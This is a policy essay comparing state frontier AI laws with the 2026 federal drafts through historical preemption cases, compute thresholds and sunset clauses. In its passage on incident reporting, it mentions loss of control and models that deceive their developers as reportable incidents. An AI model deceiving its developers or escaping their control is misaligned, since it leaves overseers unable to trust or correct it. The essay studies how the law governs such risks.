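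David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). Companies design products to meet the standard of the strictest large market. Vogel argued that once they have paid to comply, they lose little if their own government adopts the same standard, and they may gain an advantage over rivals that have not paid. They therefore support the stricter rule, or at least stop opposing it.

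The past cases only partly support the idea that complying turns companies into supporters. Carmakers accepted California's limits as the national standard. But the food industry began relabeling its products for Vermont and still got Congress to allow a weaker form of disclosure, because complying hadn't eased its fear of how shoppers would react. With spam, Congress acted before marketers had to comply. Companies seem to become supporters only when they have made an investment they can't easily reverse and the rule no longer threatens their sales.

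Frontier AI has partly followed this pattern. Large developers already publish safety frameworks, and federal drafters have borrowed text from the states. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, finds that the June 2026 House draft, the Great American AI Act, took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft's frontier sections borrow heavily from the state laws.

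A rule can spread this way without being strict. Bullock points out that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI give as much detail as its competitors do.

### The race to the bottom

The race-to-the-bottom theory, by contrast, predicts that competition between states for employers pulls standards down unless Congress sets a floor.

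Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, argued against the theory in a 1992 article, *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition*. He compared states competing for factories to sellers in a market. Suppose a state accepts somewhat dirtier air in exchange for 500 jobs. If its residents value the jobs more than the clean air, they are better off, and a federal standard that blocked the trade would make them worse off. Economists had already shown in formal models that competition between states could produce efficient standards.

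Revesz also argued that a federal floor would be a poor remedy even if competition between states did harm, because a state that could no longer attract factories with lax pollution rules could offer lower taxes or weaker safety rules instead. He did accept pollution that crosses state lines as a reason for federal regulation, since the state that benefits from a factory may not be the one harmed by its smoke.

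His first argument holds only if state governments care about what their residents lose as well as what they gain, and if no employer is large enough to dictate terms. Critics doubted both conditions. The second argument is harder to answer, but it would count against almost any federal minimum that didn't cover everything states compete on.

David Konisky tested the race-to-the-bottom theory in a 2007 study of how states enforced federal laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. If the theory is right, a state will relax its enforcement when competing states relax theirs, but will not tighten it when they tighten theirs. Konisky found that states did respond to their competitors, but not in this one-sided way.

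Among the past cases, a race to the bottom was most plausible for plant-closing laws, because they applied to employers who could choose where to locate. Only three states passed binding notice laws in the 17 years before WARN, which is consistent with such a race. But about fifteen states have since passed their own laws, several stricter than the federal law. Perhaps giving notice costs companies too little to affect where they open plants.

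The theory applies less to frontier AI, because a developer that moved its offices out of California would still want to sell there and so would gain little by leaving. Bullock describes a different race, among auditors, that the Illinois law could cause. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes one year's audit can still hire a different auditor the next year. Bullock argues that federal licensing could prevent this, and that Illinois lacks both the explicit power to write detailed rules and the staff to run a licensing system.

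### Do states copy what works?

The research only partly supports the idea that states copy laws that have proved effective. If they did, the number of states with a rule would be some evidence of its quality.

Craig Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) is good evidence that states sometimes learn. He studied the Children's Health Insurance Program, which covers children in low-income families and lets states design much of their own program. For 1998 to 2001, he compared every pair of states to see whether one had changed its program to resemble the other's. States were more likely to copy those that had raised insurance coverage among poor children and those that were politically similar to them.

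Officials in that program could see each state's results within a year or two. DellaVigna and Kim studied more than 700 policies over seven decades and found that party control has become the best predictor of copying since 2000. Most of those policies had no such simple measure of success, which suggests that the program Volden studied was an unusually favorable case for learning. DellaVigna and Kim did not test whether the policies worked, so their study doesn't contradict his.

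Butler, Volden, Dynes and Shor (2017) help connect the two findings with experiments in two national surveys. They described other cities' zoning and foreclosure policies to local officials and asked whether the officials wanted to learn more. Officials ideologically opposed to a policy were less interested, but their resistance weakened when the description stressed either that the policy had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere.

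Convenience also matters. In 2019, *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare nearly a million bills. They found that over eight years, legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely from model bills written by industry or advocacy groups, and that more than 2,100 of these copies became law.

New York adopted California's definitions less than three months after SB 53 took effect, and the Illinois legislature passed its bill two months later. Neither could have known by then whether California's law reduced any risk, so evidence of success can't explain why the frontier AI laws spread. If Congress copies the same text, it will be adopting what three legislatures found acceptable.

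### Who asked for the law

A narrower hypothesis is that the group asking for a federal law determines its form. Advocates for workers or consumers have little reason to give up stricter state rules, so a law they push through should be a floor, which states can exceed. Industry usually goes to Congress to escape state rules, so a law it requests should be a ceiling.

In most of the cases, the federal law restricted state rules when industry sought it and left room for them when workers or victims did. Unions campaigned for WARN, which set a floor. Carmakers in 1967, marketers in 2003, cosmetics companies in 2015 and food companies in 2016 all wanted uniform rules and got ceilings. Appliance makers sought national efficiency standards in the 1980s, and the resulting law overrode most state standards. Victims of intimate deepfakes campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which left state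 bans in place.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because five of the seven laws were ceilings. Guessing "ceiling" every time would get those five right, so the hypothesis does better than that guess only on the two floors.

There are counterexamples in both directions. Carmakers already wanted national standards in 1965, but that year's law left states free to set their own, and carmakers had to go back to Congress two years later to get a federal ceiling on state standards. The United Auto Workers campaigned for pension protection after Studebaker closed its Indiana car plant in 1963 and left thousands of workers without the pensions they expected. Congress protected pensions in 1974 through ERISA, which has one of the broadest preemption clauses in federal law.

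The outcome may depend more on whose votes and support the sponsors needed. WARN passed despite employers' opposition, so its sponsors had no reason to offer them uniformity. ERISA's sponsors needed employers' cooperation much more, because employers were free not to offer pensions at all. This explanation fits more cases but is harder to test, because people usually judge whose support was necessary after they know the result.

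Safety and consumer groups are asking for federal AI rules that states could exceed. In September, ARI (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders in which 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked for this "strong floor," along with mandatory standards set by the government and independent audits.

On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

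Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June House draft because its preemption reached too far. It backed the revised FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, even though the act still overrides the state frontier laws. It also signed the September letter asking for a floor. So an advocacy group may prefer a floor and still accept a narrow ceiling if the federal duties are strong enough.

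### The federal AI drafts beside the state laws

The two main federal proposals of 2026 are the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, and the draft that senators were negotiating in September. Both would take authority away from the states but require more of developers than most of the state laws do.

| | Three state laws | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Developers of the most advanced models |
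| Safety plan | Publish a framework and follow it | Same, and meet federal minimum requirements | Design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks |
| Outside review | Yearly compliance audit, in Illinois only | Yearly compliance audit; for the very largest, a licensed body also judges whether safeguards are adequate | Role of government testers in dispute |
| Incident reports | Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury | No such condition | No published terms |
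| Power to stop a model | None | Temporary orders from the Commerce Secretary | Power to block a release, with appeal to a federal court |
| Usual maximum penalty | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day | No published terms |
| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | None | No published terms |
| State authority | Kept | Removed for transparency, audits and incident reporting on frontier risks | Overrides state AI laws, with no published definition |

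The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would make a long violation much more expensive. A developer that failed to publish a framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's law if a court treated the failure as a single violation.

The bill also closes a gap that the attack on Hugging Face exposed in the states' definitions of an incident. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists loss of control as a reportable incident in itself. The June draft had also dropped the requirement of actual harm, but the Future of Privacy Forum noted that it left out models that deceive their developers. The July bill covers such deception and does not require actual harm.

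No state law has an equivalent to the bill's emergency orders. If the Commerce Secretary made a preliminary finding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could issue a provisional order stopping its development, release or internal use for 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

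The federal bill's coverage is stricter than state law for some companies and looser for others. State law requires a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $700 million in AI development spending over three years to publish a framework, but the federal bill would not. The bill would require one from a start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending, which state law does not. Because the bill would also bar state rules on the same subject, the first company would probably no longer have to publish a framework.

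The bill would give whistleblowers no new protections, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections might survive, since the preemption clause does not mention them.

### Cars, spam or microbeads

The FRONTIER Act most closely resembles the federal microbeads law, which was at least as strict as the strictest state law on most points and barred states from going further. With cars, Congress adopted California's limits and then let California keep tightening them. The FRONTIER Act would also adopt much of California's text, but it would give no state a waiver. CAN-SPAM removed California's main protection against spam, whereas this bill would keep the main state duties and add to them.

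AI rules will need much more updating than a ban on plastic beads, which limits the comparison. Bullock expects the dangers of AI to become harder to deny and states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. A federal ceiling would block those laws too, so measuring a federal bill only against the state laws of 2026 understates what states would give up.

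Outside frontier safety, the June draft was closer to what happened with spam. It would have overridden California's rules on training-data summaries and on marking AI-generated content, and put only transparency reporting by frontier developers and voluntary standards in their place, according to a guide from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

The June draft's wording might have reached further still. CAN-SPAM overrides a state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email, so a court looks mainly at the text of the state law. The draft covered laws "specifically regulating" model development, and Bullock thinks courts would have considered what a law does in practice, which would have put more of the state chatbot laws at risk. The July bill preempts state laws only on subjects that it regulates itself, which is close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock had called "a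 very reasonable compromise".

### What could weaken the drafts

Outside review is the duty most at risk of being dropped. New York's legislators, like California's, cut it from their bill after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. If Congress also cut it but kept the preemption clause, it would replace Illinois's law with a weaker federal one, as it did with Vermont's food-labeling law.

Audits could also survive but have little effect. Bullock complained that the June draft did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate. The July bill partly addresses this by requiring the licensed body to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but the consequences of a less serious failure are still unclear.

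The Senate draft could cover fewer dangers than the state laws do. Senator Cruz has said his work with Klobuchar and Thune concerns biological and nuclear threats, Stan reports, whereas the state laws also cover cyberattacks and loss of control. How strict a duty of care is in practice depends on who checks compliance. Senators were debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Without that power, officials might learn that a developer lacked such precautions only after an accident.

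When federal duties take effect could matter as much as what they require. Congress overrode Vermont's labeling law immediately, but food companies had no enforceable federal duty for more than five years. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its main rules. One of the bill's supporters, quoted in a congressional press release on the site Capitol Releases, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. That change would add little burden for developers and would protect the public if the Commerce Department missed its deadline.

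## Which early choices last

Legislators often pass an imperfect law expecting to correct it later, but Congress, for example, has not changed the size thresholds in the plant-closing act in 38 years. An early choice can last because it has made every alternative harder to adopt. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that the result depends on which option came first as well as on which was best.

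The experts who advised Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047 warned in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that early decisions about governance "can create enduring path dependencies", and they pointed to the early internet for examples (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

### Why early choices persist

Sunk costs are one reason early choices last. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on a reporting system to satisfy a state law, and the system costs $2 million a year to run. A better rule would need a different system that also costs $10 million to build but only $1 million a year to run. Legislators starting from nothing should pick the better rule. But a developer that has already built the first system would have to spend another $10 million to save $1 million a year, so it has good reason to oppose the change.

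Uniformity also helps early definitions last. When several states use the same definition, a company needs to check only once whether their laws cover it. If one state improves its definition, companies have to check twice, so the improvement must be worth more than the lost uniformity. An improvement is less likely to be worth it as more states copy the original.

Rules also create organized beneficiaries, such as companies that a law exempts or auditors who get work from it. These groups know what they would lose if the law changed. The people who would gain from a change are often more numerous but less aware of the benefit.

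### Four kinds of lock-in

Companies can build their systems around the first rule. Carmakers, for example, first fitted crankcase devices for California, then put them on cars nationwide before any federal law required it. Sunk costs best explain this kind of lock-in, so it should be weaker where changes are cheap, as with printed labels.

States can also copy a statute's wording, including its weak points. Many breach notification laws still use the wording of California's 2002 definition of a breach. California's and New York's frontier AI laws are even more alike. They "mandate identical frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

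Some of that shared text began as a concession to opponents of California's bill. Shortly before SB 53 passed, legislators narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois had copied the narrower definition by July 2026, so developers in all three states must report these kinds of incident only when they cause actual harm.

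The first state to act may gain special status. In 1967, Congress gave California the right to apply for a waiver to set its own car standards, and California is still the only state with that right under the Clean Air Act. California's members of Congress defended the right at the time, and the states that have adopted its standards now have a reason to defend it too.

Finally, Congress may pass a statute and then leave it unchanged for decades, as it has with the plant-closing act. A bill to change that law's thresholds has to pass both chambers, so employers, who never wanted the law, can keep the thresholds where they are by stopping the bill in either one.

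### A three-year tax ban that became permanent

A temporary ceiling should avoid this problem, because it ends unless Congress votes to keep it. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is a useful test of this. For three years it barred state and local governments from imposing new taxes on internet access, such as a sales tax on a household's monthly bill. It also banned discriminatory taxes on online sales, so a state could tax a book bought online, but not at a higher rate than the same book in a shop.

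The Internet Tax Freedom Act temporarily banned state taxes on internet access and did not replace them with a federal tax. It let thirteen states that already taxed access continue to do so. Congress extended the ban eight times before making it permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016).

| When Congress acted | New end date | Other changes |
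|---|---|---|
| 1998 | October 2001 | Ban begins |
| 2001 | November 2003 | None |
| 2004 | November 2007 | Ban covers DSL, a type of broadband, but not internet phone calls |
| 2007 | November 2014 | States that had repealed their taxes lose the right to bring them back |
| 2014 (twice) | December 2014, then October 2015 | None |
| 2015 (three times) | December 11, then December 22, then October 2016 | None |
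| 2016 | None | Remaining state taxes must end by June 30, 2020 |

The early renewals were not automatic. The ban expired in November 2003, and Congress did not restore it until 2004. Before the 2007 renewal, members debated for months whether to extend the ban, make it permanent or let it end, according to The Tax Adviser (2015). President Bush signed that renewal one day before the ban was due to expire.

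Opponents had reasonable objections, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2015) lists as lost revenue, interference with states' control of their own taxes and unequal treatment of similar services. A state could tax a call on an ordinary phone line, for example, but not the internet connection used for a free Skype call. By one estimate, states and cities gave up as much as $6.5 billion a year in revenue, though this assumed that all of them would have taxed internet access.

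From 2014, Congress mostly put the renewals into spending bills, which few members would vote against over internet taxes. The permanent ban passed as part of a trade bill, with support from 49 Republican and 26 Democratic senators. Lake Tahoe News (2016) attributed the measure to Republican opposition to most taxes and a popular feeling that the internet should be free. Most states had never taxed internet access, so they had no revenue to defend. Ending the ban could have added a tax to nearly every household's internet bill.

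Seven states were still collecting a combined $563 million a year when Congress decided to end their exemption. The special status they won by acting first lasted about 22 years, much less time than California's.

This history suggests that Congress might renew the ceiling on state AI laws in the June 2026 House draft, which would also last three years unless renewed. But it is one case, and a tax ban is unusually easy to renew. If an AI ceiling expired, states could again apply safety rules to a small number of companies, which is easier to defend to voters than a new tax. Congress has let some temporary laws expire, including the 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, which ended in 2004.

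Congress probably could not copy the 1998 approach exactly for AI safety. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that, under a Supreme Court ruling, Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also regulates the private companies or people involved. That makes a ceiling with federal duties, like the one in the House draft, legally safer than the moratorium without such duties that the House passed in 2025.

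### Early choices that governments reversed

Congress disapproved three of California's car waivers in 2025, New York rewrote its frontier AI law within months, and Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before enforcing it. These reversals had different causes.

Opponents of California's car waivers blocked particular standards through a procedure that needed only a simple majority in the Senate, at a time when one party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. They did not have to amend the waiver provision, which remains in the statute, so California's special status has outlasted some of the rules it allowed.

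New York's governor had leverage because she had not yet signed the bill. By custom, New York governors can agree on changes with legislative leaders, sign the original bill and have the legislature pass the changes afterward, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains. No company had to comply with the law yet. The changes also brought New York's law closer to California's, so they are evidence of one state's wording influencing another's as much as of how easily a state can revise its own law.

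Colorado's act had not taken effect either. The governor who signed it had expressed reservations, and legislators had already delayed it once. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that no other state had passed a similarly sweeping law, so Colorado did not break with a shared standard when it changed course.

Both states acted before companies had much invested in the old rule. For frontier AI, that opportunity is closing because California's law already applies and the other two will be fully in force by January 2028.

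### How a threshold of 10^26 operations ages

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold of 10^26 operations before any model on the market had crossed it. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that there is "no strong technical basis" for defining frontier models this way. The federal government has since rescinded the order, but the threshold remains in three state laws and appeared again in the June House draft.

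Two forecasts from spring 2025 suggest how quickly models will pass the compute threshold: *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

| Date | Epoch AI | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | About 30 models (10 to 80) | 24 models (12 to 38) |
| Start of 2028 | – | 47 models (27 to 81) |
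| Start of 2029 | – | 81 models (45 to 148) |
| Start of 2030 | 235 models (61 to 528) | – |

Epoch AI's ranges are based on a slow and a fast scenario for the industry, while the other forecast gives 90% prediction intervals. Epoch AI counts only notable models, and it counts versions built on the same training run as one model, so the number of products above the threshold could be higher.

The counts rise because the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If growth continued at that pace after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run in July 2027 would use about 125 times the legal threshold.

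Data centers are growing too. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the Wisconsin site could in principle train more than 40 models a month at the 10^26 threshold.

This growth will bring more models than companies under the rules, because most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But that figure is fixed, so more companies will pass it as the industry grows. KPMG says only a few companies may meet both tests now, but the number could rise quickly by 2030.

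Missing a dangerous model would be worse than covering too many safe ones, and changes in training methods make such misses more likely. Developers can distill a large model into a smaller one that keeps much of its ability. They can also use designs that activate only part of a model for each task, which reduces the computing needed (JOLT Digest, 2026).

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much training methods can matter. Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text and then refine it in a stage called post-training. Around 2024 they found ways to get far more from post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough example in which the old method needs $200 million of initial training and $2 million of post-training, while the new method reaches the same performance with $20 million of initial training and $2 million of post-training.

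GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI's database puts GPT-4.5 at about 6.4 × 10^25 operations, but such estimates are off by a factor of about two on average. GPT-5 could therefore have been above or below the computing threshold in a law like California's. If it was below, the law would not have required OpenAI to publish a risk report for its flagship model.

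Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more computing than GPT-4.5, so the largest developers may not stay near the threshold for long, though smaller developers using efficient methods could. The state laws count the operations used in the original training run and later modifications, but it is unclear whether they also count those used when a large model generates training data for a small one.

### Who can update the threshold

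California legislators twice considered letting officials change the scope of the state's frontier AI rules without a new statute. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation each year, according to LegiPlex. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power in response to the bill's opponents and instead told the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations, starting by January 1, 2027.

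The California Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover its model, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria favor a threshold based on training compute, since a company can plan the size of a training run but cannot reliably predict what the model will be able to do. The department's recommendations must also follow any definition in federal law that fits the act's purposes. If Congress adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations, California would have another reason to keep it.

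New York gave its financial regulator broad rulemaking power, which Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts with California's approach. KPMG lists updating definitions among the New York office's tasks. But a court might not let a regulator replace a number the legislature wrote into the statute. In Illinois, officials will send the legislature a yearly report that may recommend changes, but the first is not due until January 2029.

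The European Union has more ways to adjust which models its rules cover. Its threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations, but a developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can amend the threshold, and CSIS notes that European law allows officials to designate smaller models directly. In the United States, the June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing left the director of the National Security Agency to set the computing level, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

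Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center, write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. That would track the risk more closely, but developers would be less certain before training whether a model would be covered. A computing threshold seems a better compromise if it serves as a first screen and officials can add or exempt particular models. But officials could also use that power to weaken the law, and their decisions could change with each administration, as the EPA's have on California's greenhouse-gas waiver.

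### Does disclosure lead to stronger duties?

The frontier AI laws mostly require companies to publish what they do. Supporters can hope that disclosure will give legislators the evidence and confidence to demand more. But legislators may instead feel that passing a disclosure law has dealt with the problem.

Some evidence supports the second view. In 1988, Congress chose notice of plant closings over severance pay, and it never went further. Regan found that California's breach law led Congress to treat a letter as the natural response to lost data. SB 53 centers on disclosure partly because legislators removed stronger provisions. They dropped independent audits, which were to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

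Some states have added stronger duties to disclosure requirements. New Jersey requires severance pay as well as notice when a plant closes. Illinois added audits to California's model less than a year after SB 53 became law. In both cases, the state went further than a different government's earlier law, and it could do so because federal law allowed it. States lost that option for food labels when Congress barred them from requiring more than federal law does.

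Disclosure requirements therefore seem more likely to lead to stronger rules when other states are allowed to add to them. The disclosed information may matter less, since Illinois passed its audit requirement before California had published its first annual incident summary. If legislators respond to evidence, they should start proposing changes after those summaries appear in 2027.

### Ceilings, floors and sunset clauses

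Suppose Congress adopts the 10^26 threshold in 2027. Two years later, a new training method lets developers use only 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that can help make biological weapons.

Under a federal floor, any state could lower its own threshold. Developers would then face two definitions, but people in other states would probably benefit because companies sell the same models nationwide. Under a federal ceiling, only Congress, or a federal agency with the power to do so, could lower the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

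If the ceiling had a three-year sunset clause, states could act in 2030 unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have good reason to seek a renewal, and the internet tax ban shows how easily one can pass as part of a spending bill. A deadline can still be useful because it gives Congress a regular occasion to correct the law. Congress used the 2004 renewal to update the tax ban for a new kind of broadband, but lost that regular occasion when it made the ban permanent.

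Congress could also require an independent review before the deadline, though that would not guarantee a change in policy. In 2004 it ordered a study of how the tax ban affected state revenue and broadband. The Government Accountability Office delivered two reports in 2006, and the next year Congress renewed the ban for seven years.

A federal floor can also become outdated, as the plant-closing act has. States can still adopt stricter rules without waiting for Congress, but people in states that don't are left with the old federal rule.
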